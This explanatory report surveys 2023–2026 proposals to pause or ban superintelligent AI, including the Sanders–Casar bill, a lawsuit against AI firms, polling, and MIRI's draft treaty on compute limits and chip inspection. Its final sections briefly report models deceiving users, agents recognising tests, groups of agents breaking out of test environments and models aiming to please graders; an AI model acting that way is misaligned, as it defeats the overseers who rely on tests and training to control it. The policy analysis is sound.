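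ControlAI, a British nonprofit led by Andrea Miotti, focuses on legislators. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed preventing the development of superintelligence for 20 years while countries built institutions to oversee AI and researchers developed a science of safe design. A fixed period is easier to write into a treaty than a scientific standard, but 20 years could be too short or too long. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had joined ControlAI's campaign. The text they backed called superintelligence a threat to national and global security, but it asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, not a 20-year prohibition.

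*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), written after the break-ins of summer 2026, urged governments to act now rather than wait for another warning. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute had already begun to form wider alliances. All three endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen, among others. Unions and churches want limits on AI for many reasons unrelated to whether anyone can align a superintelligence. This breadth makes the alliance politically stronger, but the alliance may not hold together once a bill specifies what must stop.

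### Sanders's letter and the data centre bill

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill to stop the construction of large AI data centres, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as his partner in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes both the 2023 letter and the Statement on Superintelligence in its findings. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) also cites Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and Dario Amodei's that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

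The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Those laws would have to include federal safety reviews, protections for workers and the environment, and a say for local communities (congress.wiki, 2026). None of these conditions requires anyone to have learned how to align AI. The bill would also restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws. Companies could still train models in their existing data centres, so the bill would limit growth in computing power without stopping development. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it and had made no further progress by May.

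On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, quoting a promise from each company to stop or delay development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. He argued that the models had reached that point, citing the summer's break-ins, a report that AI had helped create new viruses, and a statement by the head of the CIA comparing AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". He told the three men to keep their promises and pause, and warned that the Senate would act if they did not.

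Sanders's complaint about broken promises resembles a call for enforcement, since he wanted the companies to do what they had already said they should do. But the promises could lead to a halt if the companies kept them strictly. OpenAI had said it would stop at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place. If nobody knows how to build strong enough safeguards, a company that keeps such a promise has to wait until somebody finds out.

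The letter was weakest on whether the companies' own conditions had been met. Each company defines its danger levels in a published framework and decides for itself when a model has reached one. Sanders asserted that capabilities were now critical but did not compare the models with those definitions, so a company could reply that its tests showed otherwise. He also wrote to only three developers, so even if all three had agreed, Google, Musk's xAI and their other competitors could have continued.

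Some legislators responded to the same incidents by asking only for the means to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July, would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm. Development would continue until it did so. MIRI wants a broader off switch that could also stop the whole industry from training new models.

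### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a more ambitious bill on 3 September and presented its text on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on less capable systems.

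The ban would apply to any person or organisation that develops or deploys superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes two definitions in the bill. A system counts if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), was broader. It included systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. By late 2026, a prosecutor could plausibly argue that some existing products meet this broader definition.

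The bill also lists warning signs that a system is approaching superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a sign to watch for. Testers have repeatedly caught models on the market deceiving users, so a ban on any system able to deceive people would already cover many of them. If that ability only prompted closer inspection, the bill would leave far more room for development.

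Building superintelligence would remain a crime under the bill even if researchers found a reliable way to align it and every expert agreed that it worked. Congress could repeal the law, but that would take a new majority and the president's signature, and the bill does not specify what evidence should lead to repeal. MIRI, by contrast, opposes a permanent ban and would end the halt it proposes once people knew enough to resume safely.

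There is a reasonable case for leaving out a condition for resuming development. Companies could lobby over any condition, and a company with billions of dollars at stake could pay for research claiming that it had been met. A permanent ban avoids that argument. It also suits people who would reject even safe superintelligence because they do not want machines to replace human judgement. But everyone else would have to give up the possible benefits indefinitely, and there would be less reason to work out how to make AI safe. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, was more cautious. Speaking personally, he told the Associated Press that a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future".

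The temporary pause, by contrast, would begin at once. It would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same threshold PauseAI uses. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that many operations, so the pause would cover most successors to today's leading products. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could happen without anyone learning how to align AI.

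It could also do them fairly quickly. The Department of Homeland Security began operating in March 2003, just over three months after the law creating it, though the government built it mostly from existing agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took about a year. If the new department took two years, researchers would have that time to make progress, but the pause would end even if they made none.

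The length of the pause could depend more on an election than on what happens in laboratories. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by making appointments quickly and approving weak rules, while one who liked it could prolong it by leaving a few posts empty. President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The department would also monitor models throughout their life cycle, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If it required strong evidence of safety before issuing a charter, the pause could in practice continue, as with PauseAI's licences. If it required only tests, security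 and honest paperwork, development would resume under the department's enforcement while no one yet knew how to make AI safe. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, promises rules for "safe and secure development" but leaves the new department to set the standard of proof.

The sponsors combine the argument from missing knowledge with other reasons. Sanders says that the companies' leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology, but he also objects to a few "Big Tech oligarchs" deciding humanity's future. He presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to their promises, though it goes well beyond them, since no company has promised never to build superintelligence. Casar compares AI with ordinary industries, which are not allowed to regulate themselves according to how much risk they will tolerate.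 Common Dreams reports that he had led dozens of legislators in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, and that he complained that executives failed to answer most of his questions.

Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". These penalties would not apply to developers abroad. The bill directs the American government to seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls, but the domestic pause would take effect even if other countries had not joined. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to the United States pausing first.

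Some employees of the companies the bill would restrict support it. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe as saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Their support is notable because they may lose work if the bill passes, but a handful of employees is little evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

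Opponents mainly cite the benefits of AI. Daniel Castro, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". ITIF (2026) expects more capable systems to speed up medical research and lower costs for families. That is a serious objection to a long pause, but Castro does not explain in his statement how anyone would make superintelligence safe. The sponsors can also reply that most existing medical tools fall below the training limit. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

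The bill did not yet have a number when Sanders and Casar presented it on 23 September, and the Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal ("OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development"). The nonprofits asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

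The plaintiffs use the leaders' warnings differently than MIRI does. They have to show that these particular companies are breaking the law by developing and selling their products. If a company admits that its product might kill everyone and continues anyway, a court might consider that unfair to the public even if a safe way to build the product exists.

The plaintiffs also face practical obstacles. California's main unfair-competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the disputed practice, and a feared catastrophe does not obviously qualify. A victory would also bind only five of the world's AI developers. But judges can alter an injunction when circumstances change, so a company could return to court with new evidence that its methods were safe. Such evidence would not help it under the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill.

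### How the demands compare

| Demand | What stops | Who must stop | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training beyond GPT-4 | All laboratories | At least six months | Time, with new safety rules expected |
| PauseAI | Training of general AI beyond GPT-4, unless safe | All countries, by treaty | No fixed end | Guaranteed safety and democratic control |
| Stop AI | General-purpose AI | All developers | Permanently | Nothing |
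| ControlAI's 2024 plan | Superintelligence | All countries | 20 years | Time |
| 2025 Statement | Superintelligence | Everyone | No fixed end | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Data centre bill | Building large AI data centres | Builders in the US | No fixed end | New federal laws |
| Sanders's August letter | AI development | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Not stated | Implicitly, the safeguards they promised |
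| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence | Anyone under US law | Permanently | Nothing short of repeal |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Systems trained on 10^25 operations or more | Anyone under US law | No fixed end | A staffed department with rules |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | The most advanced models | Five companies | Up to the court | A court decision |

PauseAI's proposal and the Statement on Superintelligence follow most closely from the premise that no one knows how to make AI safe, because neither would let development resume until someone does. Both also include a democratic requirement, so knowing how to make AI safe would not be enough. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, superintelligence would remain illegal even after a breakthrough in alignment, but work on other advanced systems could resume without one once a department was staffed.

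Someone who wants a long halt might reasonably vote for a short pause because it is the only one on offer, and hope to extend it later. But politicians may treat the end of the pause as evidence that the problem is solved. Requiring the new department to find that known safety methods are adequate before it lifts the pause would remove much of that danger. That clause would also make the bill much closer to an indefinite halt, and the bill would probably lose votes as a result.

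### What the public has said it wants

PauseAI cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans support a pause, but it does not give the questions, and the wording makes a large difference. In April 2023 YouGov told more than 20,000 American adults about the Future of Life Institute's letter and its signatories' fears, then asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". About 69% said yes and 13% said no. The question mentioned technology leaders who wanted a pause and none who opposed it. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a similar question that included objections to a pause, it estimated support at 51% and opposition at 25%.

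Even the lower figure is a clear lead for a pause, but neither question was about a halt with no end date. A person who accepts a six-month delay might reject a ten-year one. YouGov's phrase "some kinds of AI development" also let respondents imagine whatever kinds they disliked most.

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. In the poll, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The first position matches the statement and the second matches the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill, so the combined figure can't show which has more support.

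In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Stopping development was not an option in the survey. Many people would probably support a pause in one poll and regulated development in another, without having chosen between them.

Worries about AI also extend beyond safety. Fortune cites a recent poll showing that Americans have grown more concerned about AI's effects on the environment, and Axios notes that Sanders and Bannon both oppose data centres. A voter who objects to a data centre's water use may support a moratorium without having any opinion about alignment, and may stop supporting it if the company finds another source of water.

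Under the Statement on Superintelligence, public opinion would help decide whether a prohibition ended, so the wording of a poll could become legally important. A government could ask whether people favoured AI that cures cancer if it wanted to restart development, or machines that nobody can control if it wanted to continue the ban. To prevent this, legislators would have to settle the poll's wording and who conducts it before the prohibition began.

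## What would an international halt consist of?

Campaigners and legislators have said much more about what should stop than about how to check that it has stopped everywhere. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is largely about checking. Its fifteen articles would limit the computation used to train an AI system, bring most of the world's AI chips under inspection, and restrict research that could make those limits useless. People could keep using the AI systems they already have.

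Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt their exact text. They borrowed many of its mechanisms from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons to show that countries have accepted similar ones before. They describe its numbers as guesses that negotiators should revise. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium, drew on some of the same treaties.

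### The coalition

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only by unanimous agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) justifies this arrangement by citing the two countries' substantial lead in AI. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections, keep records of chips and update the technical rules. In an emergency, its director could change an important limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

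Countries outside the council would have no vote, but they would have a reason to join, because members could not normally sell them AI chips or the machines for making them. Taiwan is a special difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

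### Limits on training

The rules for a training run would depend on how many operations (FLOP) it used:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an older model | Ban |

In the middle range, a developer would have to submit its code, show inspectors its data, and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. It could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. The body could also grant exceptions, even above 10^24, for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

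The last row of the table covers models trained before the agreement. Anyone can download the weights of many of them, so governments could not stop people from using them. Scher and colleagues think governments could still prevent large modifications to these models.

The 10^24 limit is low. A run of that size would cost about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much computation, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. PauseAI's plan and the Sanders and Casar bill both use a threshold ten times higher.

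MIRI would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can measure that until after training, when a dangerous system might already exist. Developers can estimate FLOP before training starts, and inspectors can check the estimate from outside. But FLOP is an imprecise measure of capability, because a small training run with better data or methods can produce a more capable model than a large one. MIRI admits that its limit is "a gamble" that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the agreement begins. The risk grows the longer governments wait, unless they lower the limit.

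Training limits also do little to control how people use finished models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no obvious sign that existing systems could do enough AI research to bring superintelligence much closer. Models have since begun to solve research problems, and the agreement would leave them running. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would have to control the use of any model able to automate much of AI development, but they don't know how hard that would be.

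### Finding and watching the chips

Computer code is easy to copy and hide, but advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce those processors. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to where it will run.

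The draft measures computing power in units of one H100, an NVIDIA chip common in AI data centres. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect some university laboratories but very few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

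The choice of 16 depends on how long a hidden cluster would need to break the training limits. At the low numerical precision that suits AI training, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get half of that in practice. Sixteen chips would then perform 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations a second:

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

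Larger clusters would be much faster:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

Governments would therefore look for the largest clusters first. Scher and colleagues' schedule gives them one day to start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips, ten days for those above 1,000, and a hundred days for those above 100. Finding the rest could take two years. But the agreement itself gives countries only 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 chips into a declared site. A cluster of 99 chips that went undetected for two years could complete six banned training runs.

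The biggest sites would be hard to hide. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines for such a site are visible in satellite images. A cluster of sixteen H100s needs only about 11 kilowatts, so governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews and informants to find clusters that small. Smuggling makes this harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

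The limit of 16 applies to each cluster, so a country could lawfully have thousands of smaller ones. To stop people from combining them, the draft counts chips as a single cluster if a fast enough network connects them or if they work together on one task. Violators might still try to spread a training run across many sites, and MIRI discussed how to catch them in an April 2026 post.

At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the computations to check that operators had described them honestly. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so connecting chips with slow cables could make large training runs impractical. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough for remote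 checks would take two to five years to develop, so inspectors would have to work on site at first.

### Why research would have to stop too

Chip controls would become less effective as training needed less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate, close to the one Carlsmith cites, that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 after about 4.2 years. Sixteen hidden chips that would need two years to train the model today could then train it in a week.

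The hundredfold saving could come sooner than 4.2 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated a sixfold improvement each year, which would shorten the time to 2.6 years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a sixteenfold to sixtyfold improvement a year for developers matching abilities that others had already reached, which would shorten it to about 14 to 20 months.

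The highest figures are doubtful. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought even 16-fold to 26-fold might be slightly high as a measure of how fast the cost of good test scores falls, and an overestimate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. But even the slowest of these rates would undermine a fixed limit within a few years.

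However, researchers may discover better methods more slowly during a halt than they have in the past. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open how much such discoveries depend on computing power for experiments. If they depend on it heavily, chip controls would slow them too. A ban on the research itself would slow them further, but nobody knows by how much.

Gradual improvement gives inspectors time to tighten the limits, but a sudden advance might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold on its own. Somebody might also find a completely different approach to AI that needs few specialised chips, which would make chip controls much less useful.

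The draft would therefore restrict work on:

- methods that make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across unmonitored sites
- more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them

The technical body would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research that is banned. The ban would also cover funding, publishing and teaching that research. Researchers could still use AI for specific purposes such as discovering drugs or modelling the climate.

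Better data could be harder to control than better algorithms. Epoch AI suspects most of the efficiency gains may come from higher-quality training data. The approved list would cover methods for selecting and generating data, but MIRI claims only that the agreement would limit improvements in data "to some extent".

### Cheating and withdrawal

A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask it to explain itself within five days. The council could then order an inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities that threatened to produce superintelligence, including in countries that had never signed. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The attacker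 would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the threat had passed.

These rules would be much weaker against the United States and China than against anyone else. The council needs consensus to order an inspection, so either country could block one on its own territory. Each could apparently also veto a finding that it had broken the rules. Both would use their intelligence services to run their own checks, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them. But if one caught the other cheating and could not persuade it to stop, its remaining options would be sanctions, withdrawal or an attack on a nuclear-armed rival.

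A country could leave after giving twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to surrender its larger clusters and its chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Other countries could still attack its facilities if it later tried to build superintelligence.

### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues describe one possible route to the full agreement. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems, and each would begin tracking its own chips. They would then open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways to check compliance. The full restrictions would take effect only in the fourth stage.

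These early steps have some value even if the later ones never happen. A government that knows where its chips are can respond faster to an emergency, and advance warning of a training run might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But AI would keep improving throughout the first three stages, so a slow approach could leave governments enforcing the agreement against much more capable systems than it was designed for. The drafters believed in 2025 that the full agreement would be enough if governments adopted it at once, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

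### The off switch and its three rivals

In the early stages, governments would build much of the off switch that MIRI wants them to have ready. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a switch that could be used at several levels, from shutting down one rogue system to halting all frontier development for decades. Governments could build it even if they disagree about whether a halt is necessary, and some might want it mainly to protect against terrorists or hostile states.

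The paper divides a halt into three phases. If an AI system has already caused an emergency, governments first contain it. They then impose a pause lasting months or years. If American companies have a large enough lead, the United States could begin this pause alone and use the time to negotiate with others. The last phase is a worldwide moratorium lasting as long as necessary, possibly "years, decades, or centuries".

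The paper compares this plan with three other paths and rates the danger of each:

| Path | Loss of control to AI | Misuse by people | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

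In a US national project, the government would race to build superintelligence and use it to gain control over AI development everywhere. The project would have to stay ahead of China, avoid provoking a war, align the system in a hurry, turn its abilities into a decisive advantage, and prevent its own leaders from abusing that advantage. MIRI considers success unlikely because failure at any of these would ruin the plan.

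Under light-touch regulation, private companies would keep developing AI with little government interference. MIRI expects them to race each other, lose their models to foreign spies, and release systems that help terrorists make biological weapons. It also doubts that governments would stay out for long once AI became important to their armed forces.

The remaining path is a standoff in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It works only if each side can see what the other is doing and can reliably stop it in time. A project that needed fewer chips, or had better security, could destabilize the standoff, and sabotage could start a war.

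These ratings are the authors' judgements and follow mainly from how they describe each path. They rate the risk of losing control as low under a halt partly because they describe a halt that works, although they acknowledge that it would be difficult to implement. If the halt collapsed, the risk might be much closer to that of the other three paths.

The comparison also leaves out the main alternative to a halt, which is strict, well-funded enforcement while development continues. Showing that light-touch regulation is dangerous does not show that strict regulation would be. Scher and colleagues address that option separately, arguing that regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either.

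### Who would decide that the halt could end

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in their field and experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work. They also want strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development cautiously. World leaders could add other conditions, for example about unemployment or the concentration of power.

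None of these conditions appears in the fifteen articles. The agreement would have no end date, and the Executive Council could amend it whenever its members agreed. A conference of all the members would review it every three years but could not change it. In practice, the American and Chinese governments would therefore decide whether anyone had learned enough.

Whether the two governments agree to lift the halt could depend on things unrelated to alignment. A government that was behind in AI might refuse to lift a halt that protected it from its rival, however good the scientific evidence was. If both economies were struggling, the governments might restart development before the evidence was ready, and no other country could stop them. Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders might have to choose between ending the agreement and letting a secret project build advanced AI first.

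As the draft describes it, the technical body would have divisions for tracking chips, controlling research and testing models, but none for judging whether alignment research had succeeded. Its tests would help decide whether the training limits were set correctly, which is a different question from whether people could control a superintelligence.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concedes that the field lacks even a theoretical plan for solving its known problems with confidence, so nobody could write a reliable test today. That is a good reason to leave the scientific standard open, but negotiators could still settle the procedure in advance. For instance, they could appoint scientists from several countries to publish a regular assessment and require the council to explain any decision that went against it.

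### Surveillance, research and political power

A halt of this kind would require governments to watch some of their citizens closely. American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues argue that few people would need to be watched. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. The draft also includes measures meant to protect personal data and trade secrets during inspections, and its limit of 16 chips would leave nearly all home users unaffected.

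The number of people monitored could grow, though. The main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, and at least several million people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues would extend monitoring to chip designers if governments accepted the burden. They also warn that continued progress could eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and they consider monitoring such computers morally undesirable. They propose restricting a small group of researchers partly to avoid much wider surveillance later.

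They concede that restrictions on research are "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no other way to stop progress. They point out that since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created. That precedent is legally uncertain. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the doctrine violates free speech. Asilomar is a more encouraging example. Biologists meeting there, in California, in 1975 voluntarily agreed not to perform certain dangerous genetic experiments.

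Scher and colleagues hope that the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, which seems optimistic. The draft would restrict advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips, and factories use some of the same processes to make smartphone chips. The boundary between improving a medical AI system and improving AI in general could also be unclear. The technical body could redraw that boundary overnight in an emergency, leaving scientists unsure whether next month's work would be legal. Anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

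Rulers could also misuse the systems that enforce a halt to stay in power. A government with a list of AI researchers and control over the country's computing power could use both against its opponents. Scher and colleagues would limit this danger by keeping official powers narrow, sharing control between countries, and publishing how the system works. The draft also forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and promises them asylum. But when foreign officials interview a researcher, the researcher's own government may supervise, and in an authoritarian country few people would report a secret state project in front of a government official.

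Their main reply is that the present course is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. This argument is strongest for readers who think alignment might succeed. If MIRI is right that nobody could control a superintelligence built with present methods, those few people couldn't either, and the case for accepting the risks of a halt would depend on preventing extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls centralised control of computing power a major risk in its own right, and its list of unanswered questions includes how to avoid authoritarianism during a long moratorium.

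## Could the missing knowledge be gained while development is stopped?

PauseAI and MIRI want a halt to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, so people would have to learn this without building more capable AI. Some researchers doubt this is possible because they think people learn how to align AI mainly by working on new models. If they are right, a halt would keep people from learning how to make AI safe, and it might never end.

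### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose, a researcher who studies language models, made this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), six months after the Future of Life Institute's letter. She starts from the premise that engineers improve any complex system by building it, seeing how it fails, correcting it and looking again. A pause would have interrupted that cycle by limiting researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. Users could trick GPT-4 into giving harmful answers, but Belrose thought this showed only that it was easy to manipulate, as good people sometimes are.

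She also thinks alignment and capability research are almost inseparable. Her main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic used it to turn erratic text generators into assistants that were both better behaved and more useful. A rule against making AI more capable might have prevented that work.

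Belrose's third argument draws on the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general AI system to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. MIRI, which led much of this work, later said its own efforts had failed. Belrose calls this period the last "pause" and expects another one to bring a research "winter", in which plausible but false ideas become orthodox because no experiment can refute them.

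All this rests on an optimistic view of training. Developers can adjust every weight in a neural network, whereas parents cannot see or adjust the connections in a child's brain. Belrose thinks training would almost certainly weaken a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan would not help the model earn better ratings.

Evidence from the models of the next three years partly supports each side. Researchers learned how readily agents recognise tests, and how groups of agents break out of test environments, by studying systems far more capable than GPT-4, so a pause in 2023 would have delayed those discoveries. But they also make it harder to believe that alignment was going well. Højmark and colleagues' work on reward-seeking exposes a further gap, in the argument about secret plans. A model that aims to please its grader gets high scores because of that aim, so training does not push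 against it.

### What researchers could study during a halt

The years before 2020 are a poor guide to a halt that began now, because researchers then had no general models to study. MIRI's draft agreement would leave all the existing ones in use, and researchers still have a lot to learn from them. Højmark and colleagues made their discovery with versions of o3 more than a year after OpenAI released the model. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its answers, does not need a more capable model every few months.

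MIRI's failure is also weak evidence about what a halt would achieve, because its researchers may have chosen the wrong theories. The failure of the old approach doesn't show that the newer one works either, since training a chatbot to be polite may change its manner without changing what it would pursue if it had more power.

Lessons from present models might not apply to a superintelligence. Researchers could understand every model of 2026 and still be surprised by a system that can outwit them. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI responds to such objections and presents its plan to approve safe training runs partly as a way to learn from larger systems. The safety condition limits how much anyone could learn, because the most informative systems would be the ones that nobody knows how to make safe. A model slightly more advanced than present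 ones might be safe enough to approve and different enough to teach researchers something, but PauseAI does not explain how a regulator would recognise one.

A strict halt could also rule out useful alignment work. MIRI's draft would restrict research that makes general AI much more capable, and that restriction might well have covered reinforcement learning from human feedback. Regulators could make exceptions for alignment, but companies would then have a reason to describe their capability research as alignment research.

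### Whether faster progress helps alignment

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines a version of Belrose's claim made by supporters of an AI race. These supporters argue that slowing down gains little safety because it also slows alignment research. In their view, more capable systems give researchers something closer to superintelligence to study and can also help with the research.

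The two philosophers reply that faster development leaves researchers less time at every stage, even if each advance in alignment does need a new model. Suppose racing doubles the pace of development. Each generation of AI then stays at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half as much time to study it and use it in their work before a more dangerous one replaces it. They would reach each level of capability knowing less than they would have at the slower pace.

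Much safety research is also useless to developers who cannot stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as AI stays below the highest level of capability people know how to handle. Tests can warn developers that they are about to pass that level, but the warning doesn't help if a race forces them to continue.

Some of the necessary work has little to do with models. Legislatures need time to debate laws, and the United States and China would need time to negotiate an agreement that made war over AI less likely. Better AI might help a little with this work, but it can't make voters or diplomats trust each other in a month. A halt could therefore be useful even if alignment researchers learned less than they hoped.

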